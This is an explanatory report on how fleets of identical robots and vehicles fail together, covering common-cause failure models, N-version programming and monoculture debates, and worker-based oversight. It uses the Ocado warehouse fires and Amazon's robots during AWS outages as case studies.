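# Oversight of sites and fleets run by identical machines

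## How identical machines fail together, and what human workers check

A uniform fleet is a group of machines that tend to behave alike because they share the same design, software or control service. Common examples are bin-carrying robots in a warehouse, driverless trucks in a mine and driverless taxis in a city. The system builder is the company that designs and supplies the automated system, and the system operator is the company that runs it on a site. Sometimes one company is both. A lights-out site is a workplace that runs for long periods with no workers on the floor.

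Workplace oversight is how people notice that something is going wrong, step in, fix it and settle who is responsible for the harm. Most oversight methods developed around human workers. Forklift drivers differ in skill, habits and judgement, so one driver's bad habit usually stays with that driver. Copies of one robot differ in little except wear, so they all share any design flaw, and it can appear in all of them on the same day.

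The machines in a fleet may share much more than a design. Their motors and batteries may come from one production batch. They usually run the same software version, navigate by the same map and depend on the same wireless network. On many sites, a central program called the fleet software assigns tasks and routes to every machine, and it may run on a cloud service, meaning computers rented from another company. The fleet may also depend on one small group of technicians who service it and staff who provide remote assistance. Remote assistance means answering a machine's queries or suggesting what it should do from a distance, without necessarily steering it.

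Reliability engineers call a shared property that can make machines fail together a coupling factor. Rausand and Lundteigen's university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, list shared hardware, software, installation crew, maintenance staff, procedures and physical location as coupling factors. The slides distinguish these from the root cause, the basic defect whose correction would keep the failure from recurring. If a maintenance manual contains an error, the error is the root cause and technicians' use of the same manual is the coupling factor. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies both ideas to the software of digital control systems and groups components by the coupling mechanisms they share. A machine can belong to several such groups, as when a robot has the same battery type as half the fleet and the same map as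 all of it.

### Three patterns of correlated failure

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if the machines failed independently. For two machines, the probability that both are out of order is then higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Failures in a fleet can become correlated in three ways, which need different remedies.

In a common-cause failure, several machines fail because the same fault or condition affects them all. Suppose a warehouse runs 100 robots on a program that mishandles leap years. At midnight on 29 February, all 100 stop. No robot caused another to stop, and identical spares would have stopped at the same moment.

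A cascade begins in one machine and spreads to others. For example, if a robot drops a crate where two aisles cross, the robots behind it wait and the fleet software sends the rest through a neighbouring aisle. That aisle fills up, and within a quarter of an hour the whole floor has stopped, even though every robot except the first still works.

A demand surge occurs when many machines need the same limited resource at the same moment. Suppose a parade closes a street and 60 driverless delivery vans reach the barriers over ten minutes. Each van needs a remote assistant to confirm a detour, which takes two minutes, and five assistants are on duty. They can clear 25 requests in those ten minutes. The other 35 vans are still standing in the road, and the last one gets its detour confirmed 14 minutes later, even though nothing has broken down.

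The International Atomic Energy Agency has long dealt with duplicate safety equipment failing together. Its *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) does not count cascades as common-cause failures. It also gives an example that fits robots well, in which a component passes its tests but fails in real use because the tests did not reproduce real conditions. If a design error is fatal, all components of that design fail as soon as they face the same demand.

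Real incidents can mix the patterns. A network fault may reach every vehicle at once and then set off a surge of calls for help. The outcome depends heavily on the minimal-risk stop, which is the state a machine enters, usually a halt, when it cannot continue safely by its own rules. Halting may be the safest choice for a single taxi on a quiet street, but the rule is written for one vehicle at a time, and a hundred taxis following it together can block an ambulance.

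### The beta-factor model

The usual way to put a number on common causes is the beta-factor model, which the engineer K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failure rate λ of each machine into an independent part and a part that is common to the whole group. The Greek letter β stands for the common share:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The term (1 − β)λ covers failures that strike one machine alone. The term βλ covers events that strike every machine at once.

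Suppose a site has 100 robots, and each has a 0.001 probability of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days, whether or not the failures are correlated. Correlation changes how often many robots fail on the same day. If the robots fail independently, the chance that exactly ten fail on one day is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is effectively zero. If instead β, the share of each robot's failures that come from a cause affecting all of them, is 0.05, then all 100 fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 a day, or about once in 55 years.

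Over those 55 years the site would have about 2,000 robot failures on average, of which 1,900 would happen separately and 100 on a single day. A manager with twenty years of records would have about a 70 per cent chance of never having seen the shared failure, and could easily conclude that the robots fail independently. Fifty such sites, each with its own common causes of failure, would together have about one total stoppage a year. If one program ran all fifty, a fault in it could stop them all on the same day.

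Spare machines of the same kind are a weak defence, as Rausand and Lundteigen show for a pair of identical safety devices of which one is enough to do the job. If technicians test the pair at intervals of length τ, the average probability that both are dead when the need arises is about

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

Duplication squares the independent term, which makes it very small, but leaves the common term unchanged. With λτ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the independent term is 0.00003 and the common term is 0.00025, more than eight times as large.

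Engineers estimate β from operating records, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, yields values from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, allows values from 0.1 to 30 per cent and gives the most weight to operating procedures, ahead of the physical separation of the parts. These ranges are for safety equipment whose designers were trying to keep duplicates separate. A fleet whose owner wants identical machines may well have a higher β.

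The model assumes that a common event always disables every machine, so the invented site has either scattered breakdowns or a total stoppage. Ten failures on one day remain about as improbable as before, although a real fault might well hit just the ten robots with a certain battery. A later alternative, the binomial failure rate model, allows for such partial failures. In it, shocks arrive at random, and each machine fails in a shock with some probability p. With p = 0.2 and the same common share of failures, the site would lose about 20 robots every 11 years instead of 100 every 55. To use this model, however, someone must estimate how often shocks occur, including those that disable nothing and that nobody records.

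Neither model covers cascades, demand surges or the length of a stoppage. Both assume steady rates, whereas a faulty update causes failures on the day it arrives. Shorthill and colleagues note that most common-cause models rely on operating data, which do not yet exist for a new version of a program.

### Separate programs, similar mistakes

One remedy for failures caused by sameness is to have several teams write the software separately. In N-version programming, several programs for the same task run side by side and the majority output is used. The hope that this would improve reliability came from hardware, where duplicates help a great deal because parts wear out more or less independently. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for design faults in programs.

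Knight and Leveson published the classic test in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on one million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

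Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 126, a tenth of what Knight and Leveson found. A common teacher could not explain this, because programs from different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 inputs.

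The faults suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people go wrong in the same places without copying from each other. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where they should have compared the angles. This works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a machine with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems wrote a program with several of the common faults.

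Knight and Leveson cautioned that the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, that most of the programmers had worked professionally for less than a year, and that the result holds for one application. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it fails. Its advocates still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require.

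The question has become practical again because language models can write programs cheaply. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program written to one specification. The 1986 result casts doubt on whether such versions differ in the ways that matter.

Robots increasingly run on a learned control model, a neural network trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Training such a model twice is the counterpart of writing a program twice. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when this helps, in a mathematical setting where models sort inputs into two classes. A fresh training run on the same data may avoid an error that comes from random choices in the training procedure. For procedures with a certain kind of stability, the chance that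 all runs err together shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. Fresh runs do little to prevent errors caused by a gap in the data.

Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a person lying on the floor. A training set of 10,000 pictures then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such picture. If it contains none, every model trained on it has the same gap, so adding more copies of the model does not lower that chance. A set of about 46,000 pictures lowers it to 1 per cent.

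### The argument over monoculture

Monoculture is the dependence of a whole site, company or sector on one design, program or supplier. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the crops of a region that has planted only one kind. The danger is from rare shocks, and a uniform system may still do better in ordinary times.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can lead to worse results overall even when it is more accurate than the human evaluators it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a common algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the best remaining candidate on its list. For any accuracy of the human evaluators,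 there is some higher accuracy of the algorithm that produces two results. Each firm does better using the algorithm whatever its rival does, but the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own evaluators.

The proof rests on two conditions, which Kleinberg and Raghavan show hold in natural models of ranking. First, the firm that hires second gains from having its own ranking, because it must take the second name on a shared list but might find a different candidate at the top of its own. Second, it does better when its rival chooses less accurately, because good candidates are then left over. If the algorithm's accuracy rises from the human level until it just makes up for the lost second opinion, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. Switching to the algorithm would not hurt that firm, but it would leave its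 rival a poorer pool whenever the firm chose first. If the algorithm is slightly better still, both firms use it, yet together they hire worse candidates than they would with two independent evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer.

One of the same authors later co-wrote *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Hedden and Raghavan reply to the objection that one algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere by arguing that the number of jobs is fixed. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the second must hire the runner-up, so as many people end up without work as under a variety of algorithms.

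They take more seriously the objection that monoculture wastes information, since many independent judgements contain more of it than one. They reply that human judgements are far from independent, because people share prejudices and read the same documents. They add that a firm has a reason to look for candidates the common algorithm overlooks, and that a single algorithm could pool many others. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a pooled algorithm chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst.

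The argument from fixed jobs does not apply to identical machines. When one firm hires the best candidate, the next firm must choose someone else, but one robot halting does not prevent another from halting. Hedden and Raghavan name a case without this exclusivity, film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor, and they accept that a strict monoculture would probably exclude more people there. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem does not apply to machines either, because it also depends on a second firm choosing from the candidates the first has left. For a uniform fleet, the relevant worry is the old one from farming, that a single disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants.

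The argument from competition applies between companies but not within a fleet, because robots do not choose their own programs. A taxi firm whose cars keep running while a rival's are stopped will win passengers. But the people stuck behind the stopped cars are not customers of either firm, so their delay does not affect either firm's revenue.

Other points carry over well to robots. One is pooling, since a robot can combine several sensors or programs, although the whole fleet then shares the part that combines them. Another is the warning that when everyone faces the same test, learning its tricks is worthwhile. Similarly, an attacker or thief who learns how to stop one robot can then stop them all.

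The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that it explores too little, and this objection fits machines better than it fits hiring. They prove it for a setting in which many agents repeatedly choose between two options, always take the one that looks better so far, and do not interfere with one another. Over a long enough period, agents who pool all their experience are more likely to miss the better option than agents in separate groups, because an early run of bad luck with that option leads them all to abandon it at once. Robots that choose between two routes through a half-empty warehouse are in a similar position. A little randomness can be enough to fix the problem, so an operator could keep a few robots on the route that looks worse.

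Hedden and Raghavan also observe that a single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination than many different ones. The same is true for every kind of defect, and this is the best argument for uniform fleets. The strength of that argument depends on how much human workers' checking achieves by comparison.

### What human workers check

On a site run by people, much of the checking is done one person at a time. Each driver needs training, and often a licence or certificate for dangerous equipment. In the United States, an employer must evaluate every forklift operator at least every three years. If an examiner passes an unfit driver by mistake, the error affects one driver, whereas mistakenly approving an unfit driving program affects every machine in the fleet.

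Differences among workers cause some accidents and keep others from spreading. The IAEA's guidance distinguishes a slip by one maintenance crew from an error in the written procedure. The slip disables several machines only if the same crew services them within a short time, whereas the procedural error misleads every crew whenever it works. Assigning different staff to duplicate equipment may keep one crew's mistake from recurring across all of it, though single mistakes remain as frequent as before. Human-run sites therefore also have common causes of failure, such as a bad manual or a reckless production target, but a crew can notice when the manual makes no sense.

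Workers notice many problems outside their own jobs. A driver walking to lunch may smell hot wiring, hear a bearing grinding in someone else's machine or see a blocked fire door. A robot detects only what its builder gave it sensors and software to detect. Extra sensors can cover particular hazards, but only if someone has anticipated them.

Workers can also refuse dangerous orders. In 1974 two maintenance men at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor that a colleague had recently fallen through to his death. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld the federal rule that protects workers who refuse an order because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to seek another remedy. A minimal-risk stop looks like such a refusal, but the system builder wrote the conditions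 for it in advance, and the builder or operator can loosen them for every machine at once if the stops cost too much money.

If a manager doesn't act on a worker's concern, the worker can take it directly to a government inspector, and some inspections begin with such a complaint. On a lights-out site, there may be nobody present to complain. A robot's records normally go to its operator or builder, the companies an inspector may need to question, and outsiders see them only if a company shares them or the law requires it to.

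Human workers also answer for what they do. A careless driver can lose a job or a licence, and in Great Britain the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 places a duty of reasonable care on each employee as well as on the employer. Such penalties do not deter a machine. Responsibility passes to the builder, the operator, the company that maintains the network or the remote assistant who approved a manoeuvre, and each has a reason to blame the others.

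None of these checks is dependable. Workers who fear for their jobs keep quiet, tired ones overlook things, and the threat of personal blame can lead people to hide mistakes that others might have learned from. But many people make these checks, so a hazard in plain view goes unreported only if everyone who passes it misses it or stays silent.

### What a uniform fleet offers instead

A fleet can log every machine's position, speed, sensor readings and commands several times a second on every shift. These logs can include near misses that a human driver would forget or prefer not to mention. When one machine fails, investigators can search the whole fleet's logs for earlier signs of the same fault. But the logs contain only what the designers chose to record, and someone has to review them.

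An engineer can put a program through the same simulated scene ten thousand times, change one line and run it again, which no examiner can do with a driver. But tests cover only a sample of the cases a program could meet, so they can miss rare failures. The worst program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on nearly 1 per cent of the million cases, and a program with that failure rate has about one chance in seven of passing 200 random tests. A program that fails once in a thousand cases would pass them four times out of five.

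A single correction also works for every machine. The operator of a fleet can install a new version overnight, and no robot will return to the old behavior, whereas a company that finds a dangerous habit among its human drivers has to retrain them one by one, and some may relapse. An update can spread a new fault just as fast. To reduce this risk, the operator can stage the rollout, installing the update on a few machines first and on the rest only if those behave well. A staged rollout catches only the faults that appear during the trial. In the invented warehouse, five robots could have run the new program without trouble throughout January, and all 100 would still have stopped on 29 February.

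## The Ocado warehouse fires

A fault can also spread through a uniform fleet by means other than shared software. In February 2019 a fire that started at one charging robot destroyed a warehouse in Andover, in southern England. The warehouse belonged to Ocado, an online grocer that develops and operates its own robots and fleet software and licenses them to other grocers, such as Kroger in the United States. In July 2021 a second fire, at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, in south-east London, did far less damage.

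### The building at Andover

Ocado's earlier automated warehouses moved groceries on conveyor belts. Andover was the first to use robots on a grid, as NH (2019) explained in *Ocado’s First Fully Automated Distribution Center Destroyed by Fire*. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), a report by the county's chief fire officer, gives the fullest public description of the building. It had two grids, one for goods at room temperature and one for chilled goods, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Stacks of crates filled each grid, and robots drove across the top and lifted out crates as needed. Ocado did not design the grids for people to enter.

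A conventional warehouse has aisles between its racks for forklift trucks. These aisles give firefighters a way in and leave gaps that a fire must cross to reach the next rack. The Andover grids had no aisles, and a fire in the middle of one would have been 40 metres from the nearest edge. The walls also had no high-level openings, because Ocado wanted to protect the food from outside influences.

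Counts of the robots differ. The chief fire officer reported more than 500 in July 2019 and more than 1,000 in September. The lower figure may cover only the grid that caught fire, since The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters* gives 1,110 robots for the whole site and 600 for the burning area.

### From ignition to total loss

At 01:41 on 5 February, an electric arc set fire to a robot as it charged. Investigators later established the time from Ocado's security camera footage. The building had a system that sampled the air for smoke, but Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority found that it did not detect the fire as designed. An engineer saw the flames at 02:15, after the fire had burned for 34 minutes.

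The engineers tried to deal with the fire themselves instead of calling the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 02:26. Ocado staff then turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. When they realised it was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and dialled 999. The fire authority put the total delay at an hour, half of it before anyone discovered the fire and half afterwards. Insurance Journal (2019) gives the time of the alert as 02:34, which would make the delay 53 minutes.

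The Business Sprinkler Alliance, which promotes sprinklers, said that the sprinklers and the fire service initially contained the fire but that it escalated late on the second afternoon, according to the fire safety and security trade publication IFSEC Global. Firefighters tried hoses, compressed-air foam and a high-pressure lance without success. According to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*, the authorities evacuated about 100 residents because they feared that a three-tonne cylinder of toxic ammonia might explode. More than 300 firefighters worked at the height of the fire, and four needed treatment for minor smoke inhalation. The building was a total loss by the time the incident ended on 8 February.

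An engineer noticed the fire when the automatic detectors did not, and on a lights-out site it might have burned unnoticed until the sprinklers came on. But people also delayed the emergency call and turned the sprinklers off, so a lack of people does not fully explain the loss. The fire authority's reports give no reason for either action.

This mistake has also happened outside robotic warehouses. IFSEC Global described a 1990 fire at a company headquarters in Basingstoke, where the fire brigade itself turned off the sprinklers while the roof was still burning. A judge later held the brigade liable and called the decision "a bad blunder".

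It is hard to know how much the five minutes mattered. In its report, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority called the shutdown a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure to work as designed. The authority had promoted sprinklers since 2012 and reaffirmed that policy in the report, so it had a reason to stress that people had interfered with the sprinklers. It also had good evidence, including Ocado's camera footage. But the fire had been burning for 45 minutes when the sprinklers first came on, and it was deep inside a mass of fuel that firefighters could not reach.

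According to the July report, a full account would follow in September. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), the short report that accompanied that account, concluded that once the delay and the sprinkler shutdown had occurred, no firefighting could have saved the building. This conclusion came from the fire service's review of its own performance, and it leaves open whether an earlier call would have saved the building. The Ministry of Housing had separately asked the Building Research Establishment, a research organisation, to study how the building behaved in the fire, but the September report gives none of its findings. The government's later series of fire summaries, *Investigation of real fires*, covers work by a different firm, OFR Consultants.

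### One faulty charger, many identical robots

In April 2019 Ocado told its shareholders that the fire started when an electrical fault in a battery charging unit at the edge of the room-temperature grid set light to the plastic lid on top of a robot. Ocado had investigated the cause with the fire service and its insurer, FM Global. Insurance Journal reported that the charging unit was a first-generation model that Ocado used only at Andover and not at its three other automated warehouses.

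The original fault was therefore confined to one charger of a type found at one site. Its surroundings were much more uniform. The robots had the same plastic lid, so any robot at the faulty charger would have brought the same fuel to it. Thousands of closely packed crates stood next to the charger, and hundreds of robots shared the structure that held the crates.

The fire was a cascade rather than a common-cause failure. It began at one machine and spread to the rest, and the investigators did not report a second charger failure. Better chargers make a first fire less likely, and fire-resistant crates or walls limit how far it spreads.

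Because the robots were alike, hundreds of them had carried a lid that could fuel a fire, but Ocado could also fix them all after a single investigation by removing it. Ocado said that the lid "serves no practical purpose" and that the robots worked just as efficiently without it, according to the trade magazine Logistics Manager.

Removing the lid dealt only with the first thing to burn. Ocado also installed more smoke detectors and planned to add heat sensors to its room-temperature grids. Its chilled grids already had them.

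Ocado's chief executive, Tim Steiner, told reporters that the company was not worried about "a fundamental issue with the design". That is reasonable if the problem was the charger and the lid, which Ocado could replace, but less convincing if the design includes a block of combustible material that firefighters cannot enter. Retail Week reported during the fire that Hampshire's chief fire officer, Neil Odin, had described the building as "not meant for humans". His crews had to cut holes in the roof to reach the flames.

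### Did moving robots hamper the firefighters?

The article in The Times quoted an unnamed firefighter as saying that robots were still moving across the grid and getting in the crews' way. Ocado denied this, saying that a safety system had immobilised the robots as soon as the fire alarm went off, according to Zee Business' *Ocado denies robots moving when firefighters tackled warehouse blaze*. The fire service said it was unaware of the firefighter's claim, and Ocado made a legal complaint about the article.

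The fire service's reviewers later examined footage from Ocado's cameras and from cameras worn by firefighters. Neither report to the fire authority mentions moving robots as an obstacle. The claim may be true, but the public evidence for it is weak, and what the reports describe about the building is enough to explain the firefighters' difficulties.

Ocado's denial also leaves open whether robots kept working near the flames for half an hour or more before the firefighters arrived. The detection system missed the fire, so a safety system that relied on the alarm may not have stopped them.

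### The Erith fire

On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out on the grid at Erith, Ocado's largest automated warehouse. About 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, and nobody reported an injury. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the call came at 12:42 and crews had the fire under control by 02:17 the next day, more than 13 hours later. The brigade sent 15 fire engines and about 100 firefighters, and described the fire as very deep-seated.

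Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision of three robots and puts the damage at less than 1 per cent of the grid. Staff had resumed sending out orders from the site's delivery depot by 18 July, and the grid began filling orders again the following week. Ocado still had to cancel thousands of orders, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire*. By contrast, the replacement for the Andover warehouse did not begin full operations until August 2021, two and a half years after the fire there.

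Ocado credited fire protection measures at Erith, many of which it had introduced after a safety review in 2019. They may well have helped, but the two fires differed in other ways. The Andover fire began in the middle of the night, and staff fought the flames before calling for help. At Erith the emergency call came around midday, and by Ocado's account staff followed the correct procedures. The Erith fire still took more than half a day to control, although it damaged under 1 per cent of the grid, so grid fires remain difficult to fight.

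Bateman (2021), in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, described the fire as an unfortunate side effect of Ocado's focus on automation. The risk to other sites depends on why the robots collided, which Ocado did not explain in its statement. A broken wheel on one robot would be a local problem, but if the fleet software sent the three robots into each other's path, any site running the same software could have a similar collision. Ocado had robots running on the grid again within ten days, so it presumably thought the risk acceptable, but outsiders could not check its reasoning.

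### Who checked the design

Ocado refurbished and extended an older building to create the Andover warehouse. Approved Document B, England's official guidance on fire safety in buildings, treated it as large and complex. When Ocado commissioned the site in 2015, its technology was unique in Britain, so nobody there had seen how a fire behaved in such a grid. The International Code Council publishes model building codes that many American states and cities adopt. Its *The warehouse of the future… today* argues that automated storage developed faster than building and fire codes, and that many systems fall outside rules written for conventional storage.

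Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority acknowledged that the local fire service had known about the building and its risks since its first fire-safety contact with the site. The September report does not record whether the service asked Ocado for any changes. After the fire, the service's reviewers relied partly on Ocado's cooperation to get camera footage and sprinkler data. The July report published the findings after weighing Ocado's commercial interests against the public's interest in knowing the cause, though it warned that publication might affect the service's future relations with companies.

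FM Global was the most closely involved. It insured the building, designed the sprinkler system, and in 2018 gave the site an award for meeting the highest industry standards of fire protection. After the fire, it helped investigate the cause.

An insurer has good reason to oversee a site carefully, because it pays when it misjudges a risk. It can inspect the site before anything goes wrong and charge more, or refuse cover, if the owner ignores its advice. It also sees many buildings, so it can apply what it learns from one fire to the rest. The Andover award shows the limits of this oversight, because an expert assessment prevented neither the failure of the smoke detection nor the staff's decision to turn off the sprinklers. FM Global also had an interest in the investigation's outcome, since it had designed part of the fire protection.

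An insurance policy does not cover everything that society might care about. Ocado put the cost of the fire at about £100 million and expected to recover all of it from its insurers, according to IFSEC Global. Insurance spared Ocado much of the financial loss, but residents still had to leave their homes and roughly 370 workers lost their jobs, though many of those workers returned when the warehouse reopened.

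### What insurers and fire services now recommend

FM Global wrote guidance for automated warehouses after the Andover warehouse opened but before the fire there. Its *Protect Your Warehouse From Emerging Fire Risks* promotes Data Sheet 8-34, which sets out how to protect such buildings according to the racks and containers they use. The data sheet has since gained influence beyond the company's customers. Fire and Rescue NSW's *Automatic storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)* (2024) recommends that designers consider it for buildings in New South Wales, Australia. The fire service also opposes storing flammable goods in any grid that robots load from above.

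This gives a public body access to the insurer's knowledge of fires that the body may seldom see. It also makes oversight more uniform, so a mistake in one company's data sheet could be repeated in buildings that the company has never insured.

The crates are an obvious target for improvement because they can burn, and open ones can catch water from ceiling sprinklers before it reaches a fire below. AutoStore, which makes storage grids, has had independent laboratories study the problem. FG Sikring, a Norwegian fire-protection body, has published AutoStore's list of tests, including one from May 2019 that measured how much sprinkler water the top layer of crates collects.

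In January 2024 FM Approvals, the product-testing arm of FM Global, introduced a standard for crates that do not spread flames. FM Approvals' *New Standard* (2024) explains that fire crews cannot get inside grids without aisles. The test therefore assesses whether a crate can keep fire from reaching its neighbours and starting a cascade, without sprinklers or firefighters.

The Nordic insurer If covers the whole site in If's *Top-loading automated storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)*, a guidance sheet from February 2025. Several of its recommendations address weaknesses that the Andover fire exposed:

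- Owners should not put charging stations above combustible material in the grid, and should inspect the charging ports on both robots and chargers regularly.
- Fire detectors should alert the fire brigade or a permanently staffed alarm centre automatically, so that a call does not depend on someone at the site.
- The sprinklers should stay on until a firefighter on the floor has reached the seat of the fire, unless the officer in charge decides otherwise after careful evaluation.
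- The owner should invite the fire brigade to visit regularly and keep tools on site for taking the grid apart.

If also recommends an area where all the robots can gather when the detectors find a fire, preferably away from the grid and always with no goods stored underneath. Ocado said its robots at Andover instead stopped moving once the alarm went off. Stopping keeps the robots out of the firefighters' way but may leave them parked above burning crates. Sending them to a safe area removes them from the fire, provided that the grid and the wireless network still work.

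All this is advice rather than law, although an insurer can make it a condition of cover. The insurer If does not expect sprinklers alone to put out a fire in a grid. Someone will probably have to go in and put out what remains, so If advises owners to find out beforehand whether the local fire brigade would enter a burning building with nobody left inside to rescue.

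## Amazon's warehouse robots and workplace inspection

Each of the Ocado fires damaged one building, but a single software fault at Amazon could stop work in many buildings within the same hour, because its robots in hundreds of warehouses depend on common software. Those warehouses still employ hundreds of thousands of people, and government inspectors rely heavily on workers to find out what is wrong at a site.

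### The fleet and the people around it

Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, at a fulfilment centre (a warehouse that stores goods and packs customers' orders) in Japan, in a statement that Field Technologies Online (2025) reprinted on 30 June. The fleet works in more than 300 facilities and has grown quickly. Fortune (2019) counted just over 200,000 of Amazon's wheeled robots in the United States, twice as many as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the robots would soon outnumber the people in Amazon's warehouses.

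Many of the robots are low vehicles that drive under a shelf of goods, lift it and carry it to a workstation. Others carry single parcels to the chute for their destination. People unload deliveries, stock the shelves, and pick and pack customers' orders. Some also look after the robots. Fortune described a worker who entered the fenced robot area to pick up fallen toys and clear traffic jams. She wore a belt that made the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or take another route, so one person on the floor could stop part of the fleet without asking anyone.

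Amazon says it introduces new types of robot in stages. It tests a robot on one small part of the work at one site, then on another part at the same site, and then at more sites, while asking employees for their opinions. This process depends partly on people working next to the robot who can tell the engineers what it does badly.

### Forecasting robot traffic

In its statement, Amazon also introduced DeepFleet, an AI system for coordinating the robots, and claimed that it would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. Amazon Robotics followed with a technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), in August. The paper tests how well four experimental models forecast robot traffic and treats better routing as a later application. It gives no travel-time results to support the company's 10 per cent figure.

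The most accurate of the four models handles one robot at a time. It predicts the robot's next action, such as driving forward, turning, lifting a shelf or waiting. Its inputs are the robot's last five positions and actions, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor markers and the 100 nearest objects. A simple program with fixed rules then moves the simulated robots. Each robot tries to reserve the spots it needs, and waits if another robot has already reserved one of them. The model predicts the next actions from the new positions, and the cycle repeats for a minute of simulated traffic.

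The model learned by imitating recorded behaviour. It trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data, as much as 1,000 robots would produce in almost seven months of continuous running. Amazon Robotics then tested all four models on seven days of traffic from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of the training data. One measure was congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose to each other:

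congestion delay = (actual time − time on an empty floor) / actual time

If a set of trips takes 100 minutes but would take 80 if the robots could pass through one another, the congestion delay is 20 per cent. The best model's forecasts were off by 3.4 per cent of the true value, so here it would predict a delay between about 19.3 and 20.7 per cent. Its forecasts of position were less exact, with an average error of 8.7 metres even after the test allowed for differences in timing. A model that treated the floor as an image was almost ten times as large, but its congestion forecasts were off by 187 per cent.

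These errors are averages over ordinary traffic. A week of data would probably contain few rare events, such as a spill that closes three aisles at once, so a model that imitates past behaviour has few examples to draw on when one occurs.

The paper explains that one model can serve every robot of a type because such robots are "physically and behaviorally equivalent". This makes training efficient, but it also means that one error can affect many sites. If the model underestimated queues at a certain kind of junction, any routing program that relied on it could send too many robots into those junctions at every site that had them. The likely result would be traffic jams rather than crashes, provided a separate program still stopped two robots from entering the same spot.

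### The cloud outage of October 2025

A robot in one of these warehouses depends on several layers of software. A central program for the floor assigns its tasks, and that program needs data on what customers have ordered and where the goods are. According to GeekWire, Amazon's order-fulfillment systems run on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business.

On 20 October 2025, AWS had a major outage. Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) traced it to an error in an early-morning software update to DynamoDB, a database service, in Northern Virginia. Other services then failed in a chain reaction. By 3:01 p.m. Pacific time, all AWS services were working normally again, according to a company statement in Engadget's *Amazon's AWS outage on October 20 knocked services like Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite*.

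Most evidence of what happened inside the warehouses comes from anonymous Reddit posts. GeekWire quoted a worker who described the first "entire day of downtime" that was not for maintenance, with ten hours spent ready to restart at any moment. Built In's *AWS Went Down* reported that warehouse and delivery workers had posted that several internal systems failed. Customers complained of late parcels and a cancelled grocery order.

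These posts make it likely that at least one fulfilment centre did almost no work for a full shift. They do not show how many sites stopped or whether the robots themselves failed. The robots may have been working properly but had no program assigning them items to fetch.

The evidence that robots stopped is clearer for an earlier AWS outage. *Amazon outage isn't just online* (Lawler, 2021) reported that warehouse robots were motionless, delivery vans sat idle, and the apps connecting warehouse and delivery workers were down.

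The warehouses suffered a common-cause failure, although the failure inside AWS was a cascade. Testing robots at one site first, as Amazon does, offers little protection against such an outage because the fault is in a service that many established sites already use. A spare robot would not help either, since it would also be waiting for instructions.

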